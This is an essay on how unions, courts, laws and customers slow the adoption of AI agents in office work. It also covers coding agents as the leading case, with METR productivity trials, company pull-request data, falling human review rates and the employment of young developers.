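In the United States, unions are weakest in the jobs that agents could do most easily. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, about 15 percent of workers in transport and warehousing belong to a union, and about 8 percent in manufacturing, but only 1 to 2 percent in finance and in professional and technical services. The main exception is government, where about a third of employees, including many teachers and office staff, are union members. In France and Sweden, collective agreements cover most employees.

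Office workers also have less leverage when they do strike. A ship has to unload at a port, but an insurer whose claims staff walk out can send the claims to another city, or to software agents if the agents can do part of the work. To guard against this danger, video game performers won a contract that lets them suspend their consent to new AI-generated performances during a strike. The contract followed a strike that began in July 2024 and lasted nearly eleven months.

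### Hollywood, the ports and call centers

Hollywood's writers struck for 148 days in 2023. Their new contract, which ran until May 2026, didn't ban AI, but studios had to tell a writer if material they provided was AI-generated and couldn't require a writer to use AI. AI-generated text didn't count as source material, so a studio couldn't reduce a writer's credit by starting from an AI draft. The contract also set minimum numbers of writers for many television series. That clause probably protected more jobs than the AI clauses, because studios had to hire that many writers however useful the software became.

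The actors' contract of the same year covered digital replicas, which are AI copies of a performer's voice or likeness. A studio had to describe the intended use in reasonably specific terms and get the performer's consent. If it made the replica with the performer's help, it also had to pay for the days the performer would have worked. A studio that wanted to replace an actor with a wholly synthetic character had to notify the union and give it a chance to bargain. These terms remove much of the saving from AI without preventing its use, and they bind only the companies that signed.

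Dockworkers, who closed ports from Maine to Texas for three days in October 2024, won a stricter clause. Their contract, which runs until September 2030, bans equipment that works without any human involvement, but ports can add partly automated cranes if they also add union jobs. Employers can also pay unions to give up such protections. In 1960 the West Coast dockworkers' union accepted new machinery in return for about $29 million for pensions and guaranteed pay, and container shipping then spread through its ports.

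Call-center workers have done best when they bargained alongside people who were harder to replace. In 2016 nearly 40,000 Verizon employees, including the technicians who maintain its network, went on strike for about six weeks and won a promise of 1,300 new call-center jobs. Few call-center workers have such allies, so their unions have also turned to Congress. The Keep Call Centers in America Act, introduced by two senators in July 2025, would require firms to tell customers when they are dealing with AI and transfer them to a person in the United States on request. Firms would also have to give 120 days' notice before moving a call center abroad.

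### Dismissals in China and consultation in Europe

Two Chinese cases suggest that individual employees can sometimes win where no union has bargained for them. eHangzhou's *Chinese court defends labor rights in new AI-replacement case* (2026) describes a dispute involving Zhou, who checked the output of AI models for a technology company at 25,000 yuan a month. When AI took over the work, the company offered him a lower post at 15,000 yuan. He refused, so the company dismissed him and offered him 311,695 yuan.

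The Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court ruled the dismissal unlawful in a decision published in April 2026. Chinese law lets an employer end a contract after a "major change in the objective circumstances," such as a relocation or a merger. The court held that replacing a worker with AI was not such a change and that a 40 percent pay cut was not a reasonable alternative. Fortune (2026) reports that the court said in a separate statement about the case that companies can't unilaterally lay off staff or cut salaries because of technological progress.

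In the Beijing case, a man who had collected map data by hand since 2009 lost his job in late 2024 after his employer switched to automated collection. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026), arbitrators treated the switch as a business choice whose risks the employer should have foreseen, and two courts upheld their award.

Neither ruling forbids a firm from giving work to AI. Taylor Wessing notes that Chinese law still allows redundancies after major technological innovation, as well as departures by mutual agreement. The rulings mostly make it more expensive to replace workers abruptly. Le Recul's *En Chine, licencier un salarié remplacé par l'IA est illégal* puts the award in the Hangzhou case at 260,000 yuan, or about ten months of Zhou's old salary. Even if the company owed this on top of its original offer, the total would be less than two years' pay. Dismissing long-serving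 staff costs more, because Chinese severance pay is roughly a month's wages per year of service and doubles if the dismissal is unlawful. The Beijing employee could therefore claim about 30 months' pay.

Fisher Phillips' *Chinese Court Rules Employer Can’t Fire Worker Because AI Took His Job* argues that other countries have similar legal standards. France is a partial counterexample because, as Le Recul points out, its labor code lists technological change among the valid grounds for economic dismissal. The employer must still try to retrain or redeploy the employee first.

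Works councils in Europe can act before anyone loses a job. In Germany, an employer needs the council's agreement to introduce technology that can monitor employees' behavior or performance, which could well include an agent that logs every step of a shared task. The rule may not cover chatbots, since a Hamburg labor court refused in January 2024 to stop a firm from letting staff use ChatGPT through their own accounts, partly because the employer couldn't see what they did there. In France, a court in Nanterre suspended a company's AI pilot in February 2025 until consultation was complete. French law normally allows one to three months for consultation. Stan (2026), in *Employers are quietly rehiring the people AI replaced*, reports that a revised European directive will require consultation before AI layoffs, with financial penalties for firms that ignore it.

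### Quiet refusal

Employees can resist an agent without a union by instructing it badly. In a 2025 survey by the AI company Writer, 31 percent of employees admitted to undermining their employer's AI strategy. The survey counted simply not using AI tools as undermining, and Writer sells such tools, so the figure is weak evidence of deliberate sabotage. But people who expect to lose their jobs have an obvious reason not to explain which exceptions matter or carefully correct an agent's mistakes.

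This power shrinks as more work leaves a record. eHangzhou mentions reports that a company in Shandong used an AI replica of a former employee to continue his tasks. It also mentions a trend among programmers of turning people's know-how into reusable "skills" for agents. A firm with years of someone's emails and files may not need that person's help. If it does, it can pay for that help, for example with a bonus for training the agent before leaving.

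### Freelancers and outsourced staff

Freelancers have almost none of these protections. A client who prefers AI can stop posting jobs without dismissing anyone or consulting a works council. If the least protected workers are replaced first, the effects should have appeared early in online freelancing.

Xiang Hui, Oren Reshef and Luofeng Zhou found in *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment* (2023) that after ChatGPT's release, Upwork freelancers in occupations exposed to AI got about 2 percent fewer jobs each month and earned about 5 percent less. *Who Is AI Replacing?* (2024), by Ozge Demirci, Jonas Hannane and Xinrong Zhu, reports a larger effect on demand, with postings for writing, coding and similar work falling 21 percent within eight months relative to postings for work that AI could not easily do. American payrolls, by contrast, showed no clear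 effect even by early 2026.

However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of protection, because freelance projects also tend to be short and self-contained, which makes them easier to give to an AI model. Not all the work disappears, either, since OpenAI's study with Upwork found that demand shifted between kinds of work.

Latif (2026), in *AI-Driven Transformation of Platform Work*, scored the tasks in four freelance occupations in Kenya and compared the scores with a survey of 52 people in Nairobi. On a scale where 1 is the greatest risk to a worker's livelihood, software developers scored 0.37, transcribers 0.23, virtual assistants 0.21 and writers 0.05. Yet writers were the most worried of the four groups about losing work to AI, averaging 2.44 on a scale from 0 (not at all) to 4 (extremely). Developers averaged 2.00 and transcribers 1.28.

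The writers may well have been right. Their low score depends partly on the unpaid work that takes up about a third of their effort, such as finding clients and drafting proposals. Latif counts AI's help with this work as protection. But if every freelancer can write proposals faster, each job will attract more proposals, and nobody will be better off.

Interviewees also described work changing more than disappearing. Theo, a developer, recalled that writing jobs fell at first, until clients noticed quality problems and wanted someone to edit AI output. Jasper, who runs a small team, said the team now builds three websites in a week instead of a month. Unless clients want about four times as many websites, that leaves less work for everyone else. The survey dates from the first half of 2024, before agents could do much, and only 41 people answered the question about worry, so the study can't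 show whether agents have replaced Kenyan freelancers since.

Outsourced staff are in a similar position, because their employer's client can buy fewer hours when the contract comes up for renewal. But they also gain when automation works less well than expected. Stan cites the research firm Forrester, which found that 55 percent of employers regretted AI layoffs. Forrester expects firms to quietly reverse half of those layoffs, with the jobs going offshore or returning at much lower pay. If that forecast is right, low-paid workers abroad could be the first people agents replace and also the people firms hire when agents can't do the work well enough.

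### What customers say and what they choose

In a Gartner survey from December 2023, 64 percent of customers said they would prefer companies not to use AI in customer service, and 53 percent would consider switching to a competitor if a company did. These answers partly reflect the chatbots customers had used by then, many of which could only repeat text from a help page.

Experiments suggest that customers respond to knowing they are dealing with software, as well as to the quality of the service. For *Machines vs. Humans* (2019), Xueming Luo and three colleagues randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers of a financial firm to sales calls from people or from a chatbot. When customers didn't know they were talking to software, it sold as much as experienced staff and four times as much as beginners. When the chatbot identified itself at the start, purchases fell by almost 80 percent, because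 customers were curt and thought it less knowledgeable. Unwanted sales calls are an extreme case, though, since customers lose nothing by hanging up.

People who want something from the call behave differently. In Jabarian and Henkel's recruitment experiment, 78 percent of applicants who could choose their interviewer picked the AI. They knew they were choosing an AI, but they also wanted a job and may have liked being able to interview at any hour.

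Customers choose between a chatbot and a person largely by how long each takes. Suppose a chatbot takes 2 minutes, a person takes 11, and customers have to start again with a person if the chatbot fails. If the chatbot succeeds with probability p, trying it first takes 2 + 11 × (1 − p) minutes on average, which is less than 11 whenever p exceeds about 18 percent. Evgeny Kagan and two colleagues found in *AI Chatbots in Customer Service* that people avoid chatbots more than average times would justify, because they dislike the risk of having to go through two stages. A chatbot that rarely fails would remove most of that objection.

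### Klarna

The Swedish payments company Klarna launched a customer service assistant with OpenAI in February 2024. It soon handled two thirds of service chats, which Klarna equated to the work of 700 full-time agents. According to Fortune (2024), conversations took two minutes instead of 11, repeat inquiries fell by 25 percent, and Klarna expected the assistant to add $40 million to its profit that year. Outside contractors supplied much of Klarna's human customer service, so the company could cut back by buying less from them.

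Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg in May 2025 that the company had given too much weight to cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting people again, for flexible remote work, and promised that customers could always reach a person. *Firms That Replaced Human Workers With AI Are Now Having to Rehire* (IBTimes UK, November 2026) still listed Klarna and Ford as firms whose AI had fallen short.

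But Klarna didn't go back to its old system. Customer Experience Dive reports that its service cost per transaction fell from $0.32 in early 2023 to $0.19 in early 2025, while customer satisfaction, by the company's own account, held steady. By late 2025, Klarna estimated that the assistant was doing the work of 853 full-time agents and had saved $60 million. So most of the replacement happened within weeks of launch, and growth since then has been slow. Siemiatkowski has described human service as something for VIPs, which suggests that companies may come to serve customers who prefer people mainly through a premium product.

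In February 2026 Siemiatkowski said Klarna's own staff would shrink from 3,000 to under 2,000 by 2030 without layoffs, because about 20 percent leave each year, Fortune reported. If Klarna hired nobody, its staff would fall below 2,000 in less than two years, so even an adopter this enthusiastic apparently expects to fill about half its vacancies. Klarna (2026) reported third-quarter revenue of $1,009 million, up 12 percent, and a net loss of $65 million, $30 million smaller than a year earlier. Those results cover the whole business, so they don't show whether the assistant was worth its cost.

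### Commonwealth Bank of Australia

In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank said it would cut 45 customer service jobs because a new AI voice bot had reduced calls. The affected staff said calls were rising. The Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong* describes managers offering overtime and telling team leaders to answer phones. The union took the bank to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal.

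The bank reversed the job cuts in August. It told Information Age that it had not "adequately considered all relevant business considerations," apologized, and let the 45 people keep their jobs, move within the bank or leave with a payment. The union won largely because the bank's claim was wrong and easy to check. The bank also lost little by backing down, because the jobs made up under 2 percent of its 2,400 contact-center posts.

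Larger cuts followed across the industry. The Commonwealth Bank is cutting 176 technology and engineering roles but denies that the jobs are going overseas, according to iTnews' *CBA to cut 176 technology and engineering roles*. National Australia Bank is cutting 2,500 staff, most of whom will leave before Christmas, according to Information Age's *NAB cutting 2,500 staff amid 'rapid technological change'* (2026). It isn't clear how many of these jobs AI has taken over, because Australian banks have also been moving work abroad. In November the heads of the four largest banks faced a parliamentary inquiry over job cuts linked to AI and offshoring, according to The Queenslander's *Bank bosses face inquiry over AI and offshore job cuts* (2026).

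### The right to reach a person

Some laws now guarantee the access to a person that Klarna promised voluntarily. The European Union's data protection law gives people a right to human intervention when a fully automated decision, such as a loan refusal, has legal or similarly serious effects. Since June 2026, EU rules have also let consumers who buy financial services online ask for a person if the seller uses a chatbot. In December 2025, Spain passed a broader law that bars large firms from offering only automated customer service and gives them a year to comply. In the United States, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau announced plans in 2024 to make banks connect callers to a person at the press of a button, but it issued no such rule before the administration changed.

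These laws let firms use agents but require them to keep some staff. If one customer in five asks for a person, and those cases take twice as long as average, a firm still needs 40 percent of its former staff. As agents improve, fewer customers will ask for a person. A law that requires a person to make the decision has a more lasting effect, because the firm must pay for a person's time in every case.

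### Months, years or another place

Works councils and tribunals seem likely to delay most projects by months. These delays could add up if an employer had to consult again for each major new version of an agent. Customers' reluctance to use agents should fade fairly quickly where agents are faster and rarely fail, though it may last when customers are receiving bad news, making complaints or making large purchases.

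Dismissal law could delay the spread of software agents by years if employers complied by waiting for workers to leave, especially where turnover is low. Most employers will probably pay compensation instead. Union contracts like the dockworkers' can also delay automation for years, but they protect few people who work entirely on a computer.

Much of the remaining resistance affects where agents take over work. Rules that protect employees give firms a reason to replace contractors first, or to start in countries without those rules. New firms have no staff to dismiss and no works council to consult, so strong job protection may help them take business from older competitors.

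These judgments assume that the rules stay as they are. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that Stan cites, 53 percent of Americans worried that AI would put someone in their household out of work. If agents began to replace office workers as fast as the technology's most optimistic supporters expect, governments would come under pressure to turn consultation rights into vetoes, and resistance that now delays adoption by months could delay it by years.

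## Coding agents as the leading case

Software development has taken up AI agents more fully than any other field. When METR (2026) began a new trial of AI coding tools in August 2025, a growing share of developers declined to take part, even at $50 an hour, because they would have had to do half their tasks without AI. Software development is therefore the best evidence of how quickly digital labor can spread when few of the usual obstacles apply, and of how much it then adds to firms' output.

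### Why software came first

Developers already work in text. A language model can directly read a program, its error messages, its documentation and much of the discussion about it, so a coding agent seldom has to click through screens.

The work is also easy to check. Developers write automated tests, small programs that run the software and show whether it still behaves as it should. An agent can run the tests after every change, read the failures and try again without a colleague's help. AI companies can use similar tests in training by rewarding a model when its code passes, while in most other fields they have to pay experts to grade the answers.

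Developers can also undo most mistakes. Version control systems, most commonly Git, record each batch of changes as a commit that a developer can reverse. To get commits into the main version of a program, a developer opens a pull request, and a colleague normally reviews the changes before merging them. Software teams set up this procedure for people, but an agent can open a pull request just as a new hire would. Software teams therefore come about as close as any office to what the drop-in remote worker argument requires.

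A developer can usually install a coding agent in minutes and try it on one task. Many employers have encouraged developers to use these tools, and some have insisted on it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) cites Shopify, which expects every employee to use AI effectively, and Coinbase, which dismissed engineers who hadn't adopted the tools. The makers of coding agents also write code all day, so they find many of their product's faults themselves, whereas a company that sells an agent for insurance claims has to learn about most faults from its customers.

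### From autocomplete to agents that work for hours

GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, previewed its Copilot assistant in June 2021 and released it a year later. Early Copilot was an autocomplete tool that suggested the next few lines as a developer typed. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) distinguishes two later generations. Interactive agents, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, released as a research preview in February 2025, edit files and run tests alongside the developer. Autonomous agents, such as the version of OpenAI's Codex that runs on remote computers, work alone on an assignment until they finish it. By late 2026 the best agents could finish some software tasks that take a person about a week.

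Surveys show very wide use, but they count any AI tool. He and colleagues cite a Google report that put adoption among developers at 90 percent in 2025, and a Stack Overflow survey in which more than 70 percent used AI daily in 2026. For agents alone, *Agentic Much?* (2026) searched 129,134 GitHub projects for traces agents tend to leave, such as a credit as co-author of a commit. It estimated that 16 to 23 percent of the projects had adopted agents, only months after such tools became common. The equivalent estimate for February 2026 was 22 to 29 percent of projects, which is not a measure of how much code agents wrote.

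Downloads are a looser measure. In one week of August 2026, Amplifying's *Coding Agents Index* (2026) recorded 10.9 million downloads of Codex and 8.2 million of Claude Code from npm, a service that distributes software packages. One developer can download a program many times, and Anthropic prefers that people install Claude Code another way, so neither number is a count of users.

Revenue shows that customers will pay for coding agents. According to InterCapital, an investment firm, Claude Code's annualized revenue reached $1 billion in November 2025 and $2.5 billion by February 2026. Annualized revenue is typically a recent month's sales multiplied by twelve, not the amount earned over a year. Futurum's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (2026) puts the figure for all of Anthropic at $14 billion in February, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate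 Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) puts it at about $81 billion at the end of October. The October figure covers all of Anthropic's products, so it can't be compared directly with Claude Code's $2.5 billion.

Estimates of how much code AI writes range from 4 to 90 percent, because they measure different things.

- Claude Code alone wrote about 4 percent of all commits on GitHub, METR reported in February 2026.
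- Across 224 organizations, many of them AI developers, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found traces of AI in 17 percent of pull requests by the end of its study period.
- At the company that He and colleagues studied, about 90 percent of pull requests carried an internal "created by AI" label in April 2026.
- Claude writes 90 percent of its own code, according to Ducellier (2026), in *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude*, a report on Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing.

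Traces miss AI-written code that a developer pasted from a chatbot or committed under their own name, so the 17 percent is probably too low. The two 90 percent figures come from companies that adopted AI unusually early. AI's share of the code can also exceed its share of the work, since an engineer may spend a day deciding what to build and ten minutes instructing an agent, yet type none of the code.

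The volume is still growing quickly. Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026) attributed 225.8 million public commits and pull requests to agents as of December 1, 2026, up from 136.1 million as of August 28. The total is better evidence of growth than of which agent does the most, because it mixes units of very different sizes. Amplifying counts Codex by pull requests and Replit, another agent, by the automatic saves it makes after every prompt.

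### METR's trials

METR's first randomized trial suggested that all this activity might not save any time. According to the paper's abstract, quoted in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*, sixteen experienced developers completed 246 tasks in mature open-source projects on which they had worked for five years on average. METR randomly allowed or forbade AI for each task. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were leading models in early 2025.

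Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 percent. The developers thought AI had made them faster, and overestimated its benefit by about 40 percentage points. They knew their code very well, so an assistant could help them less than it would help a newcomer. The result may be weak evidence about current agents, but the developers' misjudgment is a good reason to distrust any survey that asks people how much time AI saves them.

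The second trial covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. With AI, tasks took 18 percent less time for the 10 developers who returned from the first trial and 4 percent less for the 47 new recruits. The intervals around both estimates included a slowdown of up to 9 percent. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalyzed the data and estimated a time saving of 6 percent overall and 12 percent on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially.

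METR considers these estimates unreliable and probably too low. Keen users of AI did not take part, and 30 to 50 percent of participants said they had withheld some tasks they didn't want to do without it. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without. Suppose a developer has ten tasks of ten hours each, and AI saves 6 percent on nine of them and 90 percent on the other. The total falls from 100 hours to 85.6, so leaving the tenth task out of the trial would hide more than half the saving. Some participants also ran several agents at once, which made their hours hard to record.

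Between February and April 2026, METR then surveyed 349 technical workers about how much AI had changed their work. The median answer was that AI made them three times as fast but only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable to their team, depending on the wording. METR expected this gap because people use AI for tasks that it makes quick but that hardly matter, such as building an elaborate dashboard for a small dataset. METR's own staff, who know how badly people judged AI's effect on their work in 2025, reported the smallest gains of any group.

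### The company that ordered a doubling

The study by He and colleagues uses company records rather than people's own estimates. It analyzes 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026, together with logs of who had used AI tools and how much. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told its engineers to double their output within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer.

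Developers active in a given month opened an average of 21.2 pull requests in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. The order had little immediate effect. A developer's output rose by about 12 percent when they started using AI and kept growing until it had roughly doubled after nine months. People can adopt a coding agent in an afternoon, but they evidently need most of a year to get the full benefit from it.

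The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, even though a target like this encourages people to split their work into smaller pieces. The additional pull requests were more often new features and bug fixes than routine maintenance. Longer hours explained at most a fifth of the increase. The share of pull requests that reversed earlier changes didn't rise, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality. It is weaker evidence about lasting quality, because the reversal rate doesn't reflect unnoticed faults or code that will be hard to change later.

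It is uncertain how much of the doubling AI caused, because developers chose when to start using it and the early adopters were already more productive. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adoption, relative to coworkers in the same month, and estimated a gain of about 46 percent at April 2026 usage levels. Other methods put the average effect of adoption between 14 and 42 percent. The company also had unlimited AI budgets and many new projects, so the researchers treat their results as an upper bound for the industry.

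The additional pull requests had a low token cost. Spending on Claude Code rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. If AI accounted for all 23 additional pull requests a month, each one cost about $37, not counting the time people spent reviewing it.

### Review

The extra work piled up in review. The company's pull requests grew 3.1-fold, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share with a written human comment fell from 39 to 21 percent. The share reviewed automatically by AI rose from about 19 to 84 percent. The number of pull requests that no person reviewed therefore grew about ninefold (3.1 × 32 / 11).

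Reviewers remained diligent. Each still commented on about as many changes as before, and approved roughly twice as many without comment. Even so, changes labeled as AI-written took about 20 percent longer to go from a person's first look to merging.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* reports a similar but less consistent pattern across its 224 organizations. People reviewed about 80 percent of pull requests without signs of AI, and the rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those with such signs. The gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor. The review rate fell below 30 percent for a group the paper calls fleet operators, who showed signs of much heavier automation. Their rate was only about 50 percent in early 2024, before such agents existed, so colleagues were already reviewing relatively little of their work.

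A company could accept less human review if automated reviewers catch the same faults. They may catch the obvious ones, since the reversal rate has stayed flat. But review also spreads knowledge of the code through a team. If a third of the changes go unread by people, the team may only notice the gap in its knowledge when the program fails and someone has to work out why.

### From code to products that people use

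Demirer and colleagues followed code further, to its release. They combined public GitHub records with Microsoft's data on who used which AI tools, covering more than 100,000 developers. They compared each new user of a tool with a similarly active developer from the same week one year earlier, because most developers who seem not to use AI today may be using it privately.

| Measure of activity | Level after adopting all three generations of tools |
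|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Autocomplete alone raised commits by about 40 percent, interactive agents brought the total increase to 140 percent, and autonomous agents brought it to 180 percent. But releases, the packaged versions that developers publish for others to use, rose by only 30 percent.

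Demirer and colleagues explain this with the same kind of production function that Barnett used for remote work. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output at one stage and human effort at the next, so more code is a very poor substitute for more review. If, for illustration, the two inputs have equal weight, doubling the code while human effort stays the same raises output by 21 percent, and unlimited code raises it by only 26 percent (σ = 0.25 gives ρ = −3, and 0.5^(−1/3) = 1.26). Writing code faster would soon add almost nothing to output unless agents also took over part of the later work.

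Testing is one of those later stages. Before releasing a program, teams build it from the updated code and test it. The technology publisher O'Reilly reports that the success rate of these builds fell to 70.8 percent, the lowest in five years. According to Dubach, Google's research on software teams links AI adoption to faster delivery but also to less stable software. Agents can fix many failed builds themselves, so this bottleneck may be easier to remove than the others.

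Choosing what to build is harder to hand over to agents. A developer who can add ten features a week still has to find out which of them customers want, and customers may take weeks to react to each one. This probably explains part of the gap METR reported between speed and value.

Products also need users. Demirer and colleagues counted new applications on Apple's App Store, Google Play, the Chrome Web Store and the software site SourceForge. The number of new applications had increased since mid-2025, sharply on two of the four. Yet total use of new applications in their first three months hadn't grown on any of the four, and a larger share had almost no users. The data can't show whether this was because the additional applications were poor or because people have limited time to discover and try new ones.

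The 30 percent increase in output may understate the value of the 180 percent increase in coding activity, because one release can contain many more improvements than the last. The study also leaves out software that firms write for their own use, which needs no marketing and might be where agents help most. For example, application stores would not record the benefit to a logistics company whose developers automate a tedious report.

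### Developer jobs

The estimated effect on employment depends on which measure of productivity is used. If demand for software were fixed and each developer could do twice as much, firms would need half as many developers as they do now. If the true gain were the 30 percent increase in releases, they would need 77 percent as many as now. Demand isn't fixed, however, because cheaper software makes more projects worth doing.

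Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), used payroll records to show that employment of American software developers aged 22 to 25 fell nearly 20 percent from its late-2022 peak to July 2025, while employment of older developers held up. An obvious explanation is that AI does the simple tasks that firms used to give to beginners.

The timing doesn't fit that explanation well. Job postings for developers on Indeed more than doubled during the pandemic, peaked in early 2022 and had fallen below their pre-pandemic level by the end of 2023, more than a year before Claude Code appeared. The tools of that period mostly completed lines of code, and Demirer and colleagues estimate that autocomplete raised releases by only 10 percent. Interest rates rose from near zero to above 5 percent over the same period, which hurt technology firms that depended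 on cheap capital. Many had also overhired in 2021. Starting in 2022, US tax law made firms spread the deduction for developers' salaries over five years. Congress reversed this for domestic work in 2025.

These explanations account better for an overall fall in jobs than for the difference between young and old workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young workers' employment in the occupations most exposed to AI fell relative to that of other workers, even after controlling for changes that affected each firm as a whole. But firms often stop hiring beginners before they dismiss experienced staff, so a slump could produce some of the same pattern.

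Studies also disagree about who benefits most from the tools. *Who is using AI to code?*, a study in *Science* by Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues, found that the gains went mostly to experienced developers, according to He and colleagues. In He and colleagues' own data, engineers at different levels of seniority gained by similar amounts, and managers who had written little code before gained the most.

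AI was probably a minor cause of the decline up to 2024. Its role since then is unclear, as is its effect on American payrolls in general. At the company that He and colleagues studied, total pull requests tripled while pull requests per active developer doubled, so the number of people contributing code must have grown by about half. One expanding company is not enough evidence to settle the question, but it shows that a firm can have AI write most of its code and still have more people working on software.

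### Does coding predict other office work?

People who expect rapid diffusion can treat software as an early example of what will happen in other fields. Coding agents went from a research preview to a business worth billions of dollars a year within twelve months, and no firm had to replace its equipment. Others can answer that software is a special case. The table shows rough judgments of how far software's advantages extend to four other fields.

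| Condition | Accounting | Law | Customer support | Design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The work is text or data | Mostly | Mostly | Mostly | Partly, since much depends on how things look |
| Software can check the result | Partly, since totals have to match | Rarely, apart from citations | Partly, since repeat calls reveal failures | Rarely |
| Mistakes are easy to reverse | Until payment or filing | Until signing or filing | Often, though the customer has seen them | Until production |
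| Workers choose their own tools | Rarely | Sometimes, in small firms | Rarely | Often |

Accounting comes closest to software in how easily work can be checked. A program can confirm that an invoice matches an order and that the books balance, though it will miss some wrong entries. Lawyers have no equivalent of a software test for contracts, and a badly drafted clause may do no harm until a dispute years later. Designers can safely discard a bad draft, but only the client can judge whether a good one is right.

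However, agents may spread quickly in a field that lacks some of software development's advantages. Klarna's assistant took over two thirds of the company's customer service chats within weeks, although support staff don't choose their own tools and no test can prove that an answer was helpful. Klarna had many short, separate chats, so it could measure results quickly and pass difficult cases to people. Claims processing, bookkeeping and routine legal review include similar work.

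Anthropic's IPO filing contains evidence both for and against treating coding agents as the leading case. *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Claude Cowork, an agent for general office work released as a preview in January 2026, gained users faster than Claude Code had at the same stage. Cowork had an advantage, though, because Anthropic had far more business customers by then. Coding agents still lead in spending. Business users who don't use Claude Code cost their employers less than $75 a month on average in the third quarter of 2026. The top 5 percent of Claude Code users spent about 20 times as much, or up to $1,500 a month, according to the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻's *看了招股书，我终于知道为什么Anthropic不在乎用户了* (2026). With average spending below $75, most office workers must be using AI for occasional help rather than handing it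 whole days of work.

Coding agents might also give other fields their own versions of tests and version control. Besides connecting an accounting program to a bank, an agent could write automated checks that compare every payment with an approved order, and keep a log that lets staff undo any entry. This would cost a small fraction of what a software project used to cost. The ability of coding agents to supply these tools is the best reason to think that rapid adoption in software will speed up adoption elsewhere, though most of this effect would not appear in statistics on public code and application stores.

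But the connections that offices need often involve old systems, where coding agents have helped least. At the company that He and colleagues studied, adopting AI raised output by 44 percent in code created since 2022 and by a statistically insignificant 12 percent in older code. The older code dates from 2012, which is recent for many banks and insurers. Office staff who build such tools may also lack the knowledge to finish them. O'Reilly describes a Harvard Business School study of 78 workers who used AI on tasks outside their expertise. They came up with ideas as well as the specialists, but those whose skills were furthest from the task carried it out 13 percent worse. An accountant with a coding agent could probably plan a good link to a twenty-year-old ledger, but would still want a developer to check it before using it to move money.
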